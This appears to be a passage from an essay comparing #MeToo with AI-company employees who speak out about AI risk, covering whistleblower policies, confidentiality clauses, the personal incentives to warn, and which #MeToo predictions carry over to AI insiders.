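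Harassment settlements are easier to judge than confidentiality about AI safety. A settlement like Zelda Perkins's hid an alleged crime, and Miramax had no trade secret to protect. The result of a safety test may reveal a danger and also show others how to cause it, so a rule that let staff publish everything would be reckless. Employees who could report a result to a regulator, or to a colleague with clearance, would lose much less by keeping it from the press. In January, OpenAI (2026) published a policy that protects staff who raise concerns about AI safety, the law or company rules. But such policies only work if staff know about them. The Cognitive Revolution describes a survey, which predates OpenAI's announcement, in which most insiders did not know whether their company had one.

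### Victims, culprits and remedies

The five premises leave out several things that affect whether a person speaks and what happens next.

| | Harassment | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers the harm | Mostly the speaker and women like her | Everybody, if the forecast is right |
| Whom the speaker accuses | A named man, and sometimes those who protected him | A company or an industry, often including herself |
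| What she may gain | Justice, safety at work, sometimes damages | A safer world, which the silent enjoy too |
| What she may lose | Her job, privacy and reputation | Her job, unvested equity and influence |
| What could put it right | Dismissal, prosecution, a payment | Slower development, which needs rivals or governments |

In Cheng and Hsiaw's model, a victim's reason to report grows with the seriousness of what the man did to her. An AI insider has no such personal claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher's public warning would cut the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000, and that she would pay $10 million to be certain of surviving. The warning is worth $100 to her, less than the price of an hour with a lawyer. Across eight billion people, it would save 80,000 lives on average. She will speak only if she cares a great deal about strangers, and she can always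 hope that a colleague who cares more will speak instead. Thomas said he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, but no single employee can make that trade.

Anyone who speaks up while still working at an AI company also faces an uncomfortable question about why they stay. A woman who posted "me too" did not have to explain why she was helping the man, but a researcher who says that her industry could kill everybody will hear at once that she should resign. Neel Nanda and Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind both faced this question when they gave interviews. Some people must find silence easier simply because it spares them the question.

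The people whom AI insiders accuse also respond differently. Amodei said that he largely agreed with Coxon, which someone accused of harassment could not easily say about an accuser. His agreement made speaking safer for his staff but also less effective, since they could demand little more of someone who already said the race was too fast.

By contrast, an employer could act on an accusation of harassment the same afternoon, and dozens of men lost their jobs in the first weeks of #MeToo. Dismissing the head of an AI company would leave its rivals and its models in place. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence and halt advanced development until a new regulator had set rules. Common Dreams reports that in a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive firm, 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported the bill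 and 25% opposed it. Even with public support, the bill is a long way from becoming law, and an employee who sees what happens to people who speak out may conclude that Coxon gave up his job without stopping the race.

Yet speaking out has not ruined most of the named AI whistleblowers. Of the six people in AIWI's list of named cases, which also covers Tesla and older cases at Google and Facebook, three founded organisations that now work to hold AI companies to account, and one still works for the company he criticised. Another won in court but cannot find work. However, six well-known people are a poor sample, because the list leaves out those who spoke out and then dropped from public view.

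### Which predictions carry over

Some of what the #MeToo argument predicts should hold for AI companies too:

- **Sudden waves.** People who had signed a mild letter in July were giving odds of extinction under their own names within days of Coxon's post. A shared shock or a share sale could produce the same burst, so suddenness alone does not prove that people were prompting one another.
- **The weight of credible early speakers.** Judd was famous and hard to discredit. The equivalent at an AI company would be a senior employee who still has the job, knows the systems first-hand and does not profit from the warning. One such person should move more colleagues than several who left long ago.
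- **Clauses that deter without enforcement.** Perkins feared prison for breaking an agreement that could never have sent her there, and Saunders worried about his shares after OpenAI said it did not intend to act. Neither company had to sue anybody.

Other predictions depend on features of harassment that AI warnings lack:

- **Numbers as proof.** The fortieth woman to accuse James Toback made the case against him stronger. The fortieth researcher to give a 10% chance of extinction mostly shows that the view is popular in her field.
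- **A backlog of old cases.** After October 2017 women reported assaults from decades before, and their accounts still mattered. A warning about a dangerous model is worth most before its release, so an AI insider who waits for company may speak too late to be of use.
- **Consequences for the accused.** #MeToo cost powerful men their jobs because someone had the authority to dismiss them. A wave of AI staff can change what executives say within a week, as it did in September 2026, without anyone having the power to give the staff what they asked for.
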